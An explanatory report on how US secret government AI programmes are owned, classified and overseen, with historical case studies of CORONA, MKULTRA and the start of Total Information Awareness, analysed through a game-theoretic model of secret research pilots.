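# Who controls sensitive government AI programmes, and how they come to be classified or public

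## Who can run a secret programme, and who can stop it

Governments use artificial intelligence to sift intercepted communications, find targets in drone footage and search software for flaws, and they keep much of that work secret. Every such programme has an owner, the office that holds the money, picks the staff and decides what the system may do. Lawyers, auditors, legislators and judges are among those responsible for reviewing the owner's work. How much they can see depends on classification, the legal system for keeping government information secret. AI programmes inherited nearly all of these arrangements from earlier work on codebreaking, spy satellites and nuclear weapons. Most of what outsiders know about the arrangements concerns the United States, because its agencies have declassified many old records and its officials have fought some of their disputes in public.

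### Levels, clearances and compartments

The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that presidents have set most of the classification system by executive order, though Congress has legislated on parts of it. The basic text is President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It sets three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably cause to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials designated by the president, and subordinates with written delegation can make the original decision to classify. They must be able to identify or describe the damage they fear. Anyone who later copies or summarises the material carries the marking forward and doesn't need the authority to classify.

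Information can be classified under the order only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. A company's private research on its own model therefore falls outside the order until the government acquires ownership or control of it. The information must also fit one of eight categories, and government AI easily fits several: weapons systems, intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems".

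Officials may not classify anything to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. People who lawfully hold a document can challenge its classification and appeal to a panel drawn from several departments, and outsiders can ask for a declassification review. But someone who has never seen a document will struggle to show that an official classified it for an improper reason.

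Under the order, a person may see classified information only with a favourable finding of eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. For the most sensitive work, officials add a further restriction called a compartment, to which even cleared people must be admitted individually. The most formal kind of compartment is the special access programme. Unless the president authorises someone else, only six officials and their principal deputies may create one: the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general, and the heads of the Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy departments. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules of access will not protect it, and they must review each programme every year.

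The agency that runs a programme normally keeps the access list, but the president can take control of it. In the Department of Defense (which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025), *DoD Directive 5205.07* (2024) set up an oversight committee, a senior review group and a central office for these programmes. Someone admitted to a programme may still see only a small part of it. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, describes programmes that contain compartments, sub-compartments and projects, each nested in the one before.

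### The possible owners

An office can base its claim to a sensitive AI programme on legal authority, a budget, cleared staff and computers, technical skill, or access to the president. No single office is strong in all of these, so ownership is often disputed. Control of these programmes has also become more valuable. In June 2026 President Trump directed the national security agencies to speed up their development, purchase and use of AI, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026).

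White House staff have influence with the president but few engineers. They can still run a programme by using another agency's people and deciding who gets access to it. In *Preserving the Rule of Law in the Fight Against Terrorism*, Jack Goldsmith (2007) recalled that the White House resisted when he sought clearances for the lawyers he needed to analyse a surveillance programme. At the time, he headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions bind almost the whole executive branch.

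The Pentagon has the money to run a secret programme, and its secretary can create special access programmes, but its parts compete with one another. On 27 October 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked an advisory board where the department should put its digital engineering work. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* lists the options, which range from creating a new defence agency to fixing the present arrangement.

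The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, is part of the Pentagon, but its cleared mathematicians and very large computers give it its own claim to run a secret AI programme. Hernandez (2026), in *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also put the NSA's director at the head of the committee that sets security rules for classified systems. The committee can issue binding directives, so an agency that wants to run a model on a classified network has to follow its rules.

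The CIA's claim to run a secret programme rests on its authority for covert action and its direct service to the president. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, and have supercomputers, scientists with security clearances and eighty years of experience keeping secrets. Civilian agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, are skilled at measurement and have easier relations with companies. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes how President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 split the government's work on AI and cybersecurity among the Treasury, the Pentagon, the NSA and civilian bodies including NIST. But the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce are not on the 2009 list of officials who may create a special access programme. A civilian office that wants its own programme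 needs the president's permission or a partner with the power to create one.

Which agency owns a programme also determines who in Congress hears about it. The agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories reports its special access programmes to the defence committees under *50 USC 2426*. Other departments report to their own oversight committees under the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*. The Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* requires reports on some remaining programmes to go to the congressional leadership. Moving a programme to another agency may therefore change who is told about it, even if the programme itself stays the same.

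### Who can slow a programme

Lawyers are among the first people who can stop a secret programme. In 2007 Goldsmith said the CIA had more than 100 lawyers and the Pentagon more than 10,000, and testified that nothing significant happened in either place without the approval of at least one. A lawyer's approval can also drive a programme forward. Government Executive's *Principle and Peril* (2007) recounts how, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Justice Department legal opinions shielded intelligence officials from prosecution for detention, interrogation and surveillance.

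Compartments weaken the lawyers' check by keeping legal analysis from people with relevant expertise. The Office of Legal Counsel normally collects the views of every agency with such expertise before it issues an opinion. Goldsmith testified that the State Department, which knew the law on torture, never received the draft of the August 2002 interrogation opinion for comment. The NSA's general counsel could not read the legal analysis behind one of the agency's own surveillance programmes.

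Inspectors general investigate an agency from inside, report to both its head and Congress, and have wider powers than most lawyers. Goldsmith (2016), in *Libertarian Panic, Unlawful Action, and the Trump Presidency*, credits the CIA's inspector general with effectively ending waterboarding long before the public knew of it. The Secretary of Defense and the CIA director can still each block an inquiry on national security grounds, but they must then tell Congress.

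Weapons testers have narrower powers. The Pentagon's director of operational testing reports to the secretary and to Congress on whether a major weapon works under realistic conditions, and the law makes full-rate production depend on that report. This rule suits aircraft and missiles but fits software poorly, because software has no production line and may change every few weeks. Testers, too, must be admitted to a programme's compartment before they can test it.

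Congress has the strongest formal position. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses at least thirty days before it starts a special access programme. It must normally give fourteen days' notice before it changes a programme's classification or makes classified details public. Congress can't veto these decisions under the notice rules. Members can object, but the main threat is that appropriators will refuse the next year's money. The Pentagon also had to send yearly reports on these programmes until the end of 2021, when the requirement lapsed, according to a note beneath the statute.

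How many members learn of a programme depends on its label:

| Type of programme | May officials admit that it exists? | Who in Congress hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged special access programme | Yes | The defence committees, including appropriators |
| Unacknowledged special access programme | No | The same committees |
| Waived special access programme | No | The chairs and senior minority members of those committees |
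| Covert action under limited notice | No | Eight members: the party leaders in both houses and the heads of the two intelligence committees from each party |

The Secretary of Defense issues the waiver after deciding that including certain information in a report to the full committees would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight members who may then know of the programme, and describes waived programmes as exempt from the normal notification rules. The statute's wording is narrower. It lets the secretary leave information out of reports, but does not mention the thirty-day notice. Under the Air Force's *AFPD16-7* (2017), the committees' staff directors also have access, and anyone else needs approval from the secretary or deputy secretary. For covert action, the president decides whether to limit notification, which the law allows only in extraordinary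 circumstances affecting vital interests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. A senator briefed on an AI system under these rules who cannot discuss it with a technical adviser is badly placed to judge whether the system works.

Congress has tried to narrow the gaps. Some Pentagon programmes restrict access through "alternative compensatory control measures", a lighter arrangement than a special access programme, and Title 10 of the U.S. Code also requires reports on those. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Director of National Intelligence may cut off the classified access that the defence committees already had when the defence act for 2022 became law.

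Even weak notification changes behaviour, if Robert Gates is right. Gates attended secret White House meetings for nearly twenty years, and Goldsmith quotes him as believing that "some awfully crazy schemes might well have been approved" if the people in the room had not expected hard questions from Congress. This is a participant's recollection, and there is no list of the schemes that were dropped, but it suggests that an overseer can influence decisions without ever objecting to anything.

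Courts get involved last, if at all, because someone has to sue, and people rarely know that a secret programme has affected them. The executive branch also has an office that polices secrecy, the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives. The 2009 White House order gives the office's director access to special access programmes, but an agency head can limit that access to the director and one colleague, or to the director alone.

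### Why career officials become cautious

Career officials outlast presidents and their appointees, so they can expect to answer under one administration for what they did under another. Goldsmith found that the CIA especially feared what he called "retroactive discipline", punishment under rules produced by a different political climate. Legal fees can ruin a family, and an investigation can end an official's career even when it clears them. CIA leaders encouraged their officers to buy liability insurance for this reason. In the armed services, an open inquiry can delay a promotion. A boss who wants a programme to move faster can offer little that outweighs these risks.

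Vague criminal laws also make officials cautious. An official who is unsure what is illegal avoids anything that might be, and asks a lawyer, who often answers by estimating the risk. Senator Bob Graham complained in 2002 that CIA lawyers sometimes said no because that was easier.

Graham's complaint fits one half of a pattern that Goldsmith described in his memoir *The Terror Presidency* (2007), in a passage that Truthdig reprinted. The White House and Congress press the intelligence agencies to act at the edge of the law. When something goes wrong, the same politicians fail to protect the people who acted, and the agencies pull back. Politicians then call them timid, and the pressure starts again. Goldsmith called these "cycles of timidity and aggression". Everyone involved wants protection from blame. The president wants deniability, the committees want to know enough to be informed but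 not so much that they can't criticise, the agencies want a lawyer's opinion, and the lawyers want one from the Office of Legal Counsel. Goldsmith admitted that his own actions in that office in 2004 had shown that such opinions don't reliably protect the people who depend on them.

Goldsmith is one witness who worked for one administration, and he wanted a strong presidency on a firmer legal footing. His account is still useful because he treats caution as a phase that the same officials can enter and leave within a few years. When Graham found the CIA too careful, it was already running the interrogation programme that later brought years of investigations. An outsider therefore learns little from knowing that an agency employs careful people unless they also know what its overseers last punished it for.

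### Caution, shortcuts and evasion

A programme's pace is a poor guide to whether officials are following the rules. A cautious professional (a career official, lawyer, tester or officer who avoids acts that others could later judge unlawful or reckless) may delay a legal programme. A fast programme may be proper if its speed comes from an authorised shortcut, meaning a route around normal procedure that someone with the legal power has approved and that overseers can know about. For example, the 2009 order lets an agency head show classified information to people without clearances in an emergency that threatens life, but requires the agency head to report the disclosure promptly to the office that produced the information.

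Oversight evasion means withholding a programme from people who are entitled to review it, or arranging it so that they cannot. A programme can evade oversight even if it moves slowly and lawyers are heavily involved, because the test is whether those reviewers can find out about it.

It can be hard to tell whether an official has used a secrecy power properly. A Secretary of Defense is allowed to waive a report and brief the senior committee members instead. If he does so because the full committee would object, he follows the procedure but defeats its purpose, and probably no document will record his motive. The exclusion of the NSA's general counsel raises the same difficulty. The White House had the power to restrict the access list, and used it to keep out a lawyer whose job was to advise the agency doing the work.

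### Six separate secrets

Officials can decide separately whether to disclose or classify a programme's existence, budget, technical content, capabilities, rules for use, and failures. For example, the June 2026 executive order makes public that the government will test AI models for cyber capability, and which agencies will do it. Lennett reports that the test itself is classified, although it helps determine which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass the official threshold.

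Failures are the hardest of the six. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide error but permits them to classify the vulnerabilities of systems. A test showing that an AI model misidentifies vehicles reveals both an error and a vulnerability. An official can classify the result to protect the system and hide the error at the same time, and nobody outside the compartment could tell which was the motive.

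The Pentagon has also begun to bring AI into the classification process. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. His memo calls for a limited deployment within 180 days, led by the Air Force secretary and overseen by the under secretary for intelligence and security, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In August an Air Force notice had described hundreds of officials classifying information with outdated programs, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, according to Lawrence's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). By 24 November the Pentagon was rolling out a new system for handling classified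 material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026), which the outlet tagged with ACME's name.

If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. That phrase could mean either a database of decisions that people have made or a system that makes them. The 2009 order suggests a database, since it reserves original decisions for officials who hold the authority and can describe the damage disclosure could cause. Software is better suited to applying existing guides to new documents, which probably accounts for most classification work.

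Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes in both directions but could also produce mistakes faster. He also worried that an adversary could assemble a secret from many individually harmless releases. A further problem for overseers is that a model trained on past markings may learn to over-classify as well as learning the rules. The Pentagon did not immediately answer when reporters asked which AI models the pilot would use.

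### Two expectations about secret programmes

Two accounts of what secrecy does to the people inside a programme lead to opposite predictions.

Goldsmith, writing two weeks after Donald Trump's election in 2016, gave the fullest statement of the view that cautious professionals who keep the rules run secret programmes. He argued that the new president would control only the top layer of the intelligence agencies, meaning three political appointees at the CIA and, he believed, just the director at the NSA. Below them were permanent officials with expertise, long memories and skill at infighting, hundreds of lawyers who remembered what had happened to their predecessors, and inspectors general who answered partly to Congress. The press and the courts provided outside checks. He predicted that these people would block clearly unlawful orders. He was much less confident that they would stop a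 president who acted unwisely but within the law, and he did not rule out unlawful action after a devastating attack. This was a forecast from 2016, so it cannot show how officials behave in 2026.

The rival account is that secrecy attracts officials who evade the rules, and then shields them. Whoever draws up the access list can leave out the people most likely to object. Those who remain tend to agree with one another, and the later investigation that cautious officials fear becomes less likely. The best evidence for this in the same body of writing again comes from Goldsmith, who in his 2007 testimony described a small circle of like-minded lawyers whose errors wider consultation would have caught. By 2016 he thought such internal secrecy could not recur. A reader may accept his description of the early 2000s but doubt this prediction, since it depends on later presidents leaving the new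 safeguards in place.

A short access list can encourage caution, because everyone on it knows that an investigator would have few names to check. Whether this restrains them must depend on whether they expect an investigation.

Historical records can help test the two accounts. If cautious professionals prevail, the files should contain refusals, written objections and requests for legal cover from people inside the compartment, and overseers should hear of trouble from the programme's own staff. If evasion prevails, the records should show that likely objectors were left off the access list and that overseers learned of the programme from a newspaper. The record is biased, however, because scandals and lawsuits lead to the release of files that stay closed when officials quietly comply, and the most successful evasion may have left no files at all.

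## CIA research in the early Cold War: CORONA and MKULTRA

In the 1950s the CIA ran two research programmes that few people in government knew about. CORONA produced the first reconnaissance satellite, which photographed the Soviet Union. In MKULTRA, staff looked for drugs and techniques that could control a person's mind, and gave LSD to people without their consent. Both programmes bypassed the usual rules on contracts and accounts. Surviving records show how officials behaved when they expected almost nobody to check their work.

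In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) use the two programmes to argue that secrecy can make an agency more inventive. Most research on innovation favours open organisations, where colleagues share ideas freely. Joseph and Poznansky accept that open agencies innovate, but think these agencies will never try some ideas. A manager in an open agency refuses even a small pilot study of a strange or distasteful idea because he will be blamed if it goes wrong. In a secret agency, a researcher can run the pilot without a manager's approval and come back with evidence.

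### How the model works

The argument is based on a game between a researcher ("she") and a manager ("he") in the same agency. The researcher has an idea that will help or harm the country's goals by an amount π if the agency deploys it, with negative values meaning harm. Neither player knows π at the start, but both know how likely each possible value is, and the expected value is e₀. A pilot study improves the idea by an amount θ and produces a noisy measurement of π.

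The researcher moves first. She can drop the idea, ask for a pilot, or run one in secret. If she asks, the manager can order the pilot or refuse it. Both see the result of any pilot, and the manager then decides whether to deploy. An open agency works the same way, except that the researcher cannot run a pilot in secret.

The pilot has a cost k and deployment has a cost c. These costs are mainly political, such as accusations of waste, an inquiry after a fatal accident, or prosecution. Whoever makes a decision bears its full cost, and the other player bears a fraction x of it (between 0 and 1) because the two work in the same place. If the agency deploys, both players receive the whole benefit. In the payoffs below, D is the manager (the "decider") and R is the researcher.

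| How the pilot began | Manager's payoff if the agency deploys | Researcher's payoff if the agency deploys |
|---|---|---|
| He approved it | π + θ − c_D − k_D | π + θ − x(c_R + k_R) |
| She ran it in secret | π + θ − c_D − x·k_D | π + θ − x·c_R − k_R |

If the manager rejects the idea after a pilot, each player loses only their share of the pilot's cost. If nobody runs a pilot and nothing is deployed, both players get zero.

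Before any pilot, the manager can estimate the chance λ that its result will persuade him to deploy, and the average effect e₁ of the idea in those cases. An open agency drops the idea when two conditions hold:

- e₀ < c_D, so deploying the idea untested is not worth the cost. (The article prints k_D here, but the payoffs require c_D.)
- λ(e₁ + θ − c_D) < k_D, so the manager expects to gain less from a pilot than it costs him.

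The researcher will run the pilot in secret if λ(e₁ + θ − x·c_R) > k_R. She knows no more than the manager does, but she goes ahead because she pays for the pilot and he will pay most of the cost of deployment if the results are good. Joseph and Poznansky call this cost passing.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the article. A project costs 20 to deploy. It has a 10% chance of being based on a sound idea, in which case it pays 100, and otherwise it pays nothing. It would return 10 on average if deployed untested, which is less than it costs, so the manager rejects it.

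Now suppose that a pilot costs 5 and reveals for certain whether the idea is sound. The agency would then spend the 20 only on a sound idea. The pilot is worth 0.1 × 80 − 5 = 3, so the manager should run it. But if approving it in the open also does him 10 worth of political damage, its value to him falls to −7 and he rejects it, even though the idea is worth testing. In the model's terms, e₀ is 10, e₁ is 100, λ is 0.1, θ is zero and k_D is 15, and both conditions for rejection hold.

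Some projects of this kind would not go ahead even in secret. Let x be 0.25, so that the player who didn't make a decision takes a quarter of the blame. A researcher who runs the pilot in secret expects 0.1 × (100 − 5) = 9.5 from it before counting its cost. If the cost to her is also 15, she gives up too. She goes ahead only if it is below 9.5, perhaps because she worries less about a scandal than her manager does. Each row below includes the basic 5 for the pilot.

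| Political cost of the pilot (manager / researcher) | Value to him if he approves it | Value to her if she runs it in secret | Value to him if she runs it in secret | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 | She asks and he approves |
| 10 / 10 | −7 | −5.5 | 4.25 | Nobody tests the idea |
| 10 / 3 | −7 | 1.5 | 4.25 | Secret pilot |
| 4 / 4 | −1 | 0.5 | 5.75 | Secret pilot |

In the bottom row, the researcher and the manager have the same aims and face the same downsides, but she still hides the pilot from him. Joseph and Poznansky stress this result because the standard theory of managers and subordinates predicts that subordinates hide their work only when their aims differ from their manager's.

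When both players face equal costs, though, secrecy makes a difference only if the pilot's total cost falls within a narrow range, between 8 and 9.5. The width of that range is λ × c × (1 − x), so for a given deployment cost it shrinks as success becomes less likely. When success is unlikely, the theory depends mostly on the researcher minding scandal less than her manager does.

### Why a manager may choose not to look

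Joseph and Poznansky then let the manager inspect all of the researcher's work without any penalty for looking. Standard theory predicts that he will always look. In this version of the game, a manager who has received no request for a pilot doesn't know whether one is under way or how controversial it is. If he looks and finds one, he can shut it down or let it continue and bear its full consequences as if he had approved it.

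In the bottom row of the table, if the manager looks, he must choose between losing 1 by letting the pilot continue and getting zero by stopping it, so he stops it. If he doesn't look, his expected payoff is 5.75. He therefore does better by not asking, even though he may well guess that the researcher is hiding something he would have forbidden.

The manager prefers ignorance as long as the expected cost of a hidden pilot is below λ(e₁ + θ − c_D)/x. This threshold is 32 in the example, where no researcher would run a secret pilot costing more than 9.5. But the result depends on x being low. If ignorant managers took as much blame as informed ones, x would be 1, and a researcher with the same costs as her manager would gain nothing by hiding a pilot from him.

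Secrecy also lets the researcher invent her results. The manager therefore needs someone who cares little about the ethics or politics of the pilot but a great deal about whether the finished product will damage the country. Joseph and Poznansky call such people "unscrupulous patriots". For her judgement about deployment to match his, c_R must equal c_D/x. In the example c_R is 80, four times c_D, because she will bear only a quarter of it. A researcher like this should also abandon a project once the pilot shows it doesn't work.

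Congress could raise x by passing laws that hold managers responsible for what they failed to ask about. Joseph and Poznansky suggest it might not, because legislators want the inventions too and because wider reporting inside an agency gives foreign spies more chances to learn its secrets.

The model predicts secret pilots in two situations. In the first, a pilot would do little political damage, but nobody can tell whether the idea will help or harm. Joseph and Poznansky use autonomous weapons to illustrate such disagreement, and they place CORONA in this category. In the second, where they place MKULTRA, the idea looks very valuable but testing it would cause a scandal.

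### CORONA

The Air Force division that managed ballistic missiles started the satellite project as WS-117L. The United States already had the U-2 spy plane, but the Soviet Union was getting better at thwarting American reconnaissance. After Lockheed won the contract, Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, ruled that nobody could build a mock-up or an experimental vehicle without his approval. Congress also received and approved the programme's details. WS-117L was classified, but Joseph and Poznansky count it as internally open because the team could not run a pilot without their manager knowing.

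Quarles refused to approve serious development of satellites, though he was not hostile to them. He preferred proven technology, and nobody had yet put a satellite in orbit. Like many officials, he also feared being accused of waste later. The administration wanted to cut defence spending that it considered noncritical, and President Eisenhower was promoting a "space for peace" policy that a military satellite might seem to contradict.

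Colonel Frederic Oder and his colleagues responded with a plan called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it had cancelled WS-117L and replaced it with a scientific satellite, while the CIA secretly restarted the project and sped it up. Some of the team had worked on the U-2, so they knew how the CIA could run such a project outside the normal development cycle.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The National Reconnaissance Office's *CORONA* describes a White House meeting that December between Richard Bissell of the CIA, Major General Bernard Schriever, who headed WS-117L, and others, including the president's staff assistant. They agreed to split off the part of the project that would return film to Earth and run it as a crash programme. Eisenhower approved CORONA on 7 February 1958. Because the press had linked WS-117L to spying, he told the Air Force to pretend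 to cancel the film-return work and secretly pass it to the CIA. Bissell ran the programme there in partnership with the Air Force.

The CIA's main advantage was that its director was the only government employee who could spend funds without vouchers, the records that show what a payment was for. Joseph and Poznansky think this "almost certainly" kept Congress from interfering. Eisenhower wanted only a handful of people to know about the project, and he apparently approved it in a note on the back of an envelope. Officials relied so heavily on spoken briefings that the project files contain few official records from the twelve weeks around the decision.

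The CORONA satellites flew under the public name Discoverer and kept failing for more than a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* recounts that Discoverer II, launched on 13 April 1959, dropped its capsule on the wrong side of the planet. Two missions in June missed their orbits because the engines gave too little thrust. Eisenhower and Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, began asking questions. Two more failures in August grounded the programme, and engineers found that the re-entry system was getting colder than its design allowed. The next two flights had system and camera problems, and Discoverers IX and X failed in February 1960. Discoverer 14 finally brought film back from orbit. It lifted off on 18 August 1960, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Discoverer 14 changed the face of reconnaissance*.

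The cover story probably helped CORONA survive these failures. Newspapers could report each lost capsule, but readers would have taken it for part of a scientific project. Few legislators knew about the spy satellite, so few could have tried to cancel it. Eisenhower and Dulles, who knew, let the engineers keep trying.

Quarles's refusal fits the model well, but Eisenhower's approval fits it less well. Joseph and Poznansky treat CORONA as close to a natural experiment, in which an open agency rejected an idea that a secret one took up. But Sputnik came between the two decisions and changed policymakers' minds about whether satellites were feasible and how much they mattered, so the Air Force might have approved the project openly by 1958. Joseph and Poznansky call the period after Sputnik effectively a separate case. Eisenhower also approved the programme before the first launch, so no researcher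 ran a pilot without his knowledge. Secrecy mainly hid his decision from the Soviet Union, the press and most of Congress.

### MKULTRA

By the early 1950s American officials believed that the Soviet Union and China had mastered mind control. The CIA began its own experiments in 1950, under the code names BLUEBIRD and ARTICHOKE. In a memo that year, a CIA official asked the director to approve the work himself, bypassing the usual review committee, so that as few people as possible would know about it.

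Dulles authorised MKULTRA in April 1953. He set aside $300,000 free of financial controls and wrote in a memo that security ruled out the usual contracts. He ordered the bookkeepers to pay on the signatures of Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran the programme, and Willis Gibbons, who headed the CIA's technical staff. Richard Lashbrook, Gottlieb's senior colleague, reportedly said later that the paperwork submitted for signature did not match the projects.

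Gottlieb had no background in intelligence. Joseph and Poznansky argue that Dulles chose him because he fit the "unscrupulous patriot" type in their model. According to a history they quote, other parts of the CIA no longer wanted to experiment on people, but the technical staff were willing to. If that is right, the CIA employed cautious professionals, but Dulles gave the work to Gottlieb instead.

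In San Francisco, sex workers lured people to a CIA safe house, where staff secretly gave them LSD and watched the effects. Other experiments used prisoners overseas. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, lists hypnosis, isolation and sensory deprivation among the CIA's other techniques. Many of the subjects were American citizens, and they often did not know they were part of an experiment.

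Only Gottlieb and Lashbrook knew exactly what MKULTRA was doing, according to a biographer of Gottlieb whom Joseph and Poznansky cite. Richard Helms, a manager between Gottlieb and Dulles, knew more than Dulles did, though how much more is unclear. In May 1953 he called LSD "dynamite" and asked to be told whenever anyone planned to use it. The CIA's inspector general in 1957 learned of the project only after leaving that post. He then strongly opposed it, and according to a Senate report, he might have ended it in 1957 if he had known.

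The Psychological Strategy Board was a short-lived review body outside the CIA under Presidents Truman and Eisenhower. Maret (2018), in *Murky Projects and Uneven Information Policies*, finds that secrecy and inconsistent rules on sharing information largely shielded BLUEBIRD, ARTICHOKE and MKULTRA from the board as well.

In late 1953 CIA staff gave LSD to Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, without telling him. Some days later he fell to his death from a hotel window. Investigators inside the CIA found that the technical staff had failed to take normal precautions, and Dulles wrote to Gottlieb criticising his poor judgement in giving the drug to an unwitting man without medical safeguards. The letter was not a formal reprimand and did not harm Gottlieb's career. One senior official had warned that a reprimand would dampen the staff's "spirit of initiative and enthusiasm". The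 investigators did not examine the rest of MKULTRA, and the experiments continued.

The CIA's inspector general reviewed the whole MKULTRA programme in 1963, ten years after it began. He found that many medical authorities considered this kind of research unethical, that some of the activities raised questions of legality, and that the technical division had exclusive control of the programme's administration, records and accounts. His report gave two reasons for the secrecy. Disclosure could prompt foreign intelligence services to act in the same field, and it could provoke a "serious adverse reaction" among the American public. Only the first would be a valid reason under today's classification order.

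The CIA was shutting the programme down by then. Gottlieb had concluded that the drugs and techniques affected people too unpredictably to be useful in operations. Helms was still arguing for tests on unwitting people in 1963.

In 1973 Gottlieb destroyed the MKULTRA files on a verbal order from Helms, by then the CIA's director. The loss of the files hampered later congressional inquiries. Some records survived elsewhere, and in December 2024 the National Security Archive published a collection of more than 1,200 documents on the CIA's behavioural research.

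The Senate's Church Committee established in the mid-1970s that the CIA had kept secretly giving people LSD for years after it knew the danger. The committee said this showed "a fundamental disregard for the value of human life". It also found that nobody had sought approval for the most controversial work from Congress or the rest of the executive branch. Gottlieb later told a Senate subcommittee that he had found the work extremely unpleasant but thought the nation's survival might depend on it. Families of victims eventually sued. A case could proceed against Gottlieb but not Helms, because nobody alleged that Helms had taken a direct part in the drugging.

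### How well MKULTRA fits the model

The early history of MKULTRA closely resembles the model. Dulles arranged the funding so that he would not see the details, chose a man who would not be squeamish, and asked few questions afterwards. The lawsuits also targeted the researcher who knew everything and spared a manager who could claim some distance from the work.

Olson's death fits the model less well. The model predicts that a manager who learns of something controversial will shut down at least the part he has seen. Dulles learned that a man had died after CIA staff drugged him without his knowledge, but he did not stop the tests on unwitting people. Joseph and Poznansky emphasise that he never widened the investigation, which does look like a choice not to know more. But by then he knew enough to act. A simpler explanation is that he saw little risk in knowing, because he did not expect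 anyone outside the CIA to find out. In the model, secrecy changes who takes the blame without reducing the total, but in the CIA of the 1950s it also made it unlikely that anyone would be blamed.

Helms is a further problem for the theory because he knew a good deal and supported tests on unwitting subjects. Joseph and Poznansky reply that the model works in an agency with several layers, as long as someone in the hierarchy doesn't know what the people below are doing. That is reasonable, but almost every secret programme has someone in that position, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

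The evidence about motives is also thin. Gottlieb never explained why he kept details from his managers. The evidence that they would have stopped him comes mostly from later accounts, when CIA officials had good reason to distance themselves from MKULTRA. Gottlieb eventually admitted that the drugs were useless, which matches the prediction that patriots give up on failed ideas, but he took nearly ten years to do so.

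Two cases also can't test the model's predictions about large numbers of projects. It predicts that agencies reject more ideas after secret pilots than after open ones, and that the few successes are more radical. Checking this would require a list of secret pilots, including those that researchers quietly dropped, and no such list is public.

### What separated the satellite from the drug experiments

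CORONA and MKULTRA were protected in much the same way. As CIA director, Dulles funded both without normal accounting and let very few people know about them. CORONA had the stronger authority within the government because the president approved it. His decision resembles an authorised shortcut around procurement, since he had the power to make it, although most of Congress could not have known about it. MKULTRA's staff evaded oversight by hiding their most controversial work from everyone who might have stopped it, including the CIA's own inspector general.

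The people who chose to run CORONA bore most of its risk. A failed launch wasted public money and embarrassed its sponsors. In MKULTRA, the gravest risk fell on people who did not know they were in an experiment and so could not refuse, ask for a doctor or complain afterwards.

The model leaves such people out because it includes only losses to the researcher and the manager. Suppose the secret pilot in the worked example also does 12 units of harm to a stranger. The pilot's value to the country falls from 3 to −9, but the table does not change, so in the bottom two rows the researcher still runs the pilot and the manager still benefits. Harm to outsiders affects the decision only if it troubles the researcher's or the manager's conscience, or if they expect someone to discover it. Secrecy makes discovery less likely, which removes much of the reason to consider the harm.

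CORONA's results were also easier to check. Engineers could see whether a capsule had come back with usable film, and they could trace a failure to a weak engine or a cold component and fix it. MKULTRA had no comparable test. Connelly, in *How US Intelligence Agencies Hid Their Most Shameful Experiments*, argues that secrecy protected the people involved from embarrassment and prosecution, but made it much harder to vet an experiment's design, confirm its results or repeat it. That may help explain why Gottlieb's team worked for so long before he concluded that the drugs were no use.

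Quarles was cautious about the satellite, and some CIA officials were cautious about experiments on people. In hindsight, only the caution about experiments was justified, but officials in the 1950s could not have distinguished the useful programme from the abusive one by how much caution each provoked. They could have asked whether either programme put outsiders at risk without their consent. A consent requirement, enforced by someone with access to the programme, would have stopped the LSD tests on unwitting people without affecting CORONA. Holding every manager responsible for what he failed to ask would also have discouraged those tests, but according to the model it would have discouraged some useful secret pilots too.

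## Total Information Awareness: a public programme that moved into the secret budget, 2002–2006

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays companies and universities to do risky research, began work on software to look for terrorist plots in very large collections of records. It called the programme Total Information Awareness (TIA). DARPA ran most of TIA in public, unlike CORONA and MKULTRA, which were secret from the start. Congress passed a law closing the programme in September 2003 after a fight over privacy, but the same law let intelligence agencies carry on with some of the technology in their classified budget.

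### What the software was for

The hijackers of 2001 left traces that nobody connected before the attacks. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) lists flight training with no interest in take-off or landing, one-way tickets bought late with cash, foreign deposits in bank accounts, and phone records that linked the men to one another. The combination could be suspicious even if each act was legal. DARPA wanted software that would detect such a combination before an attack.

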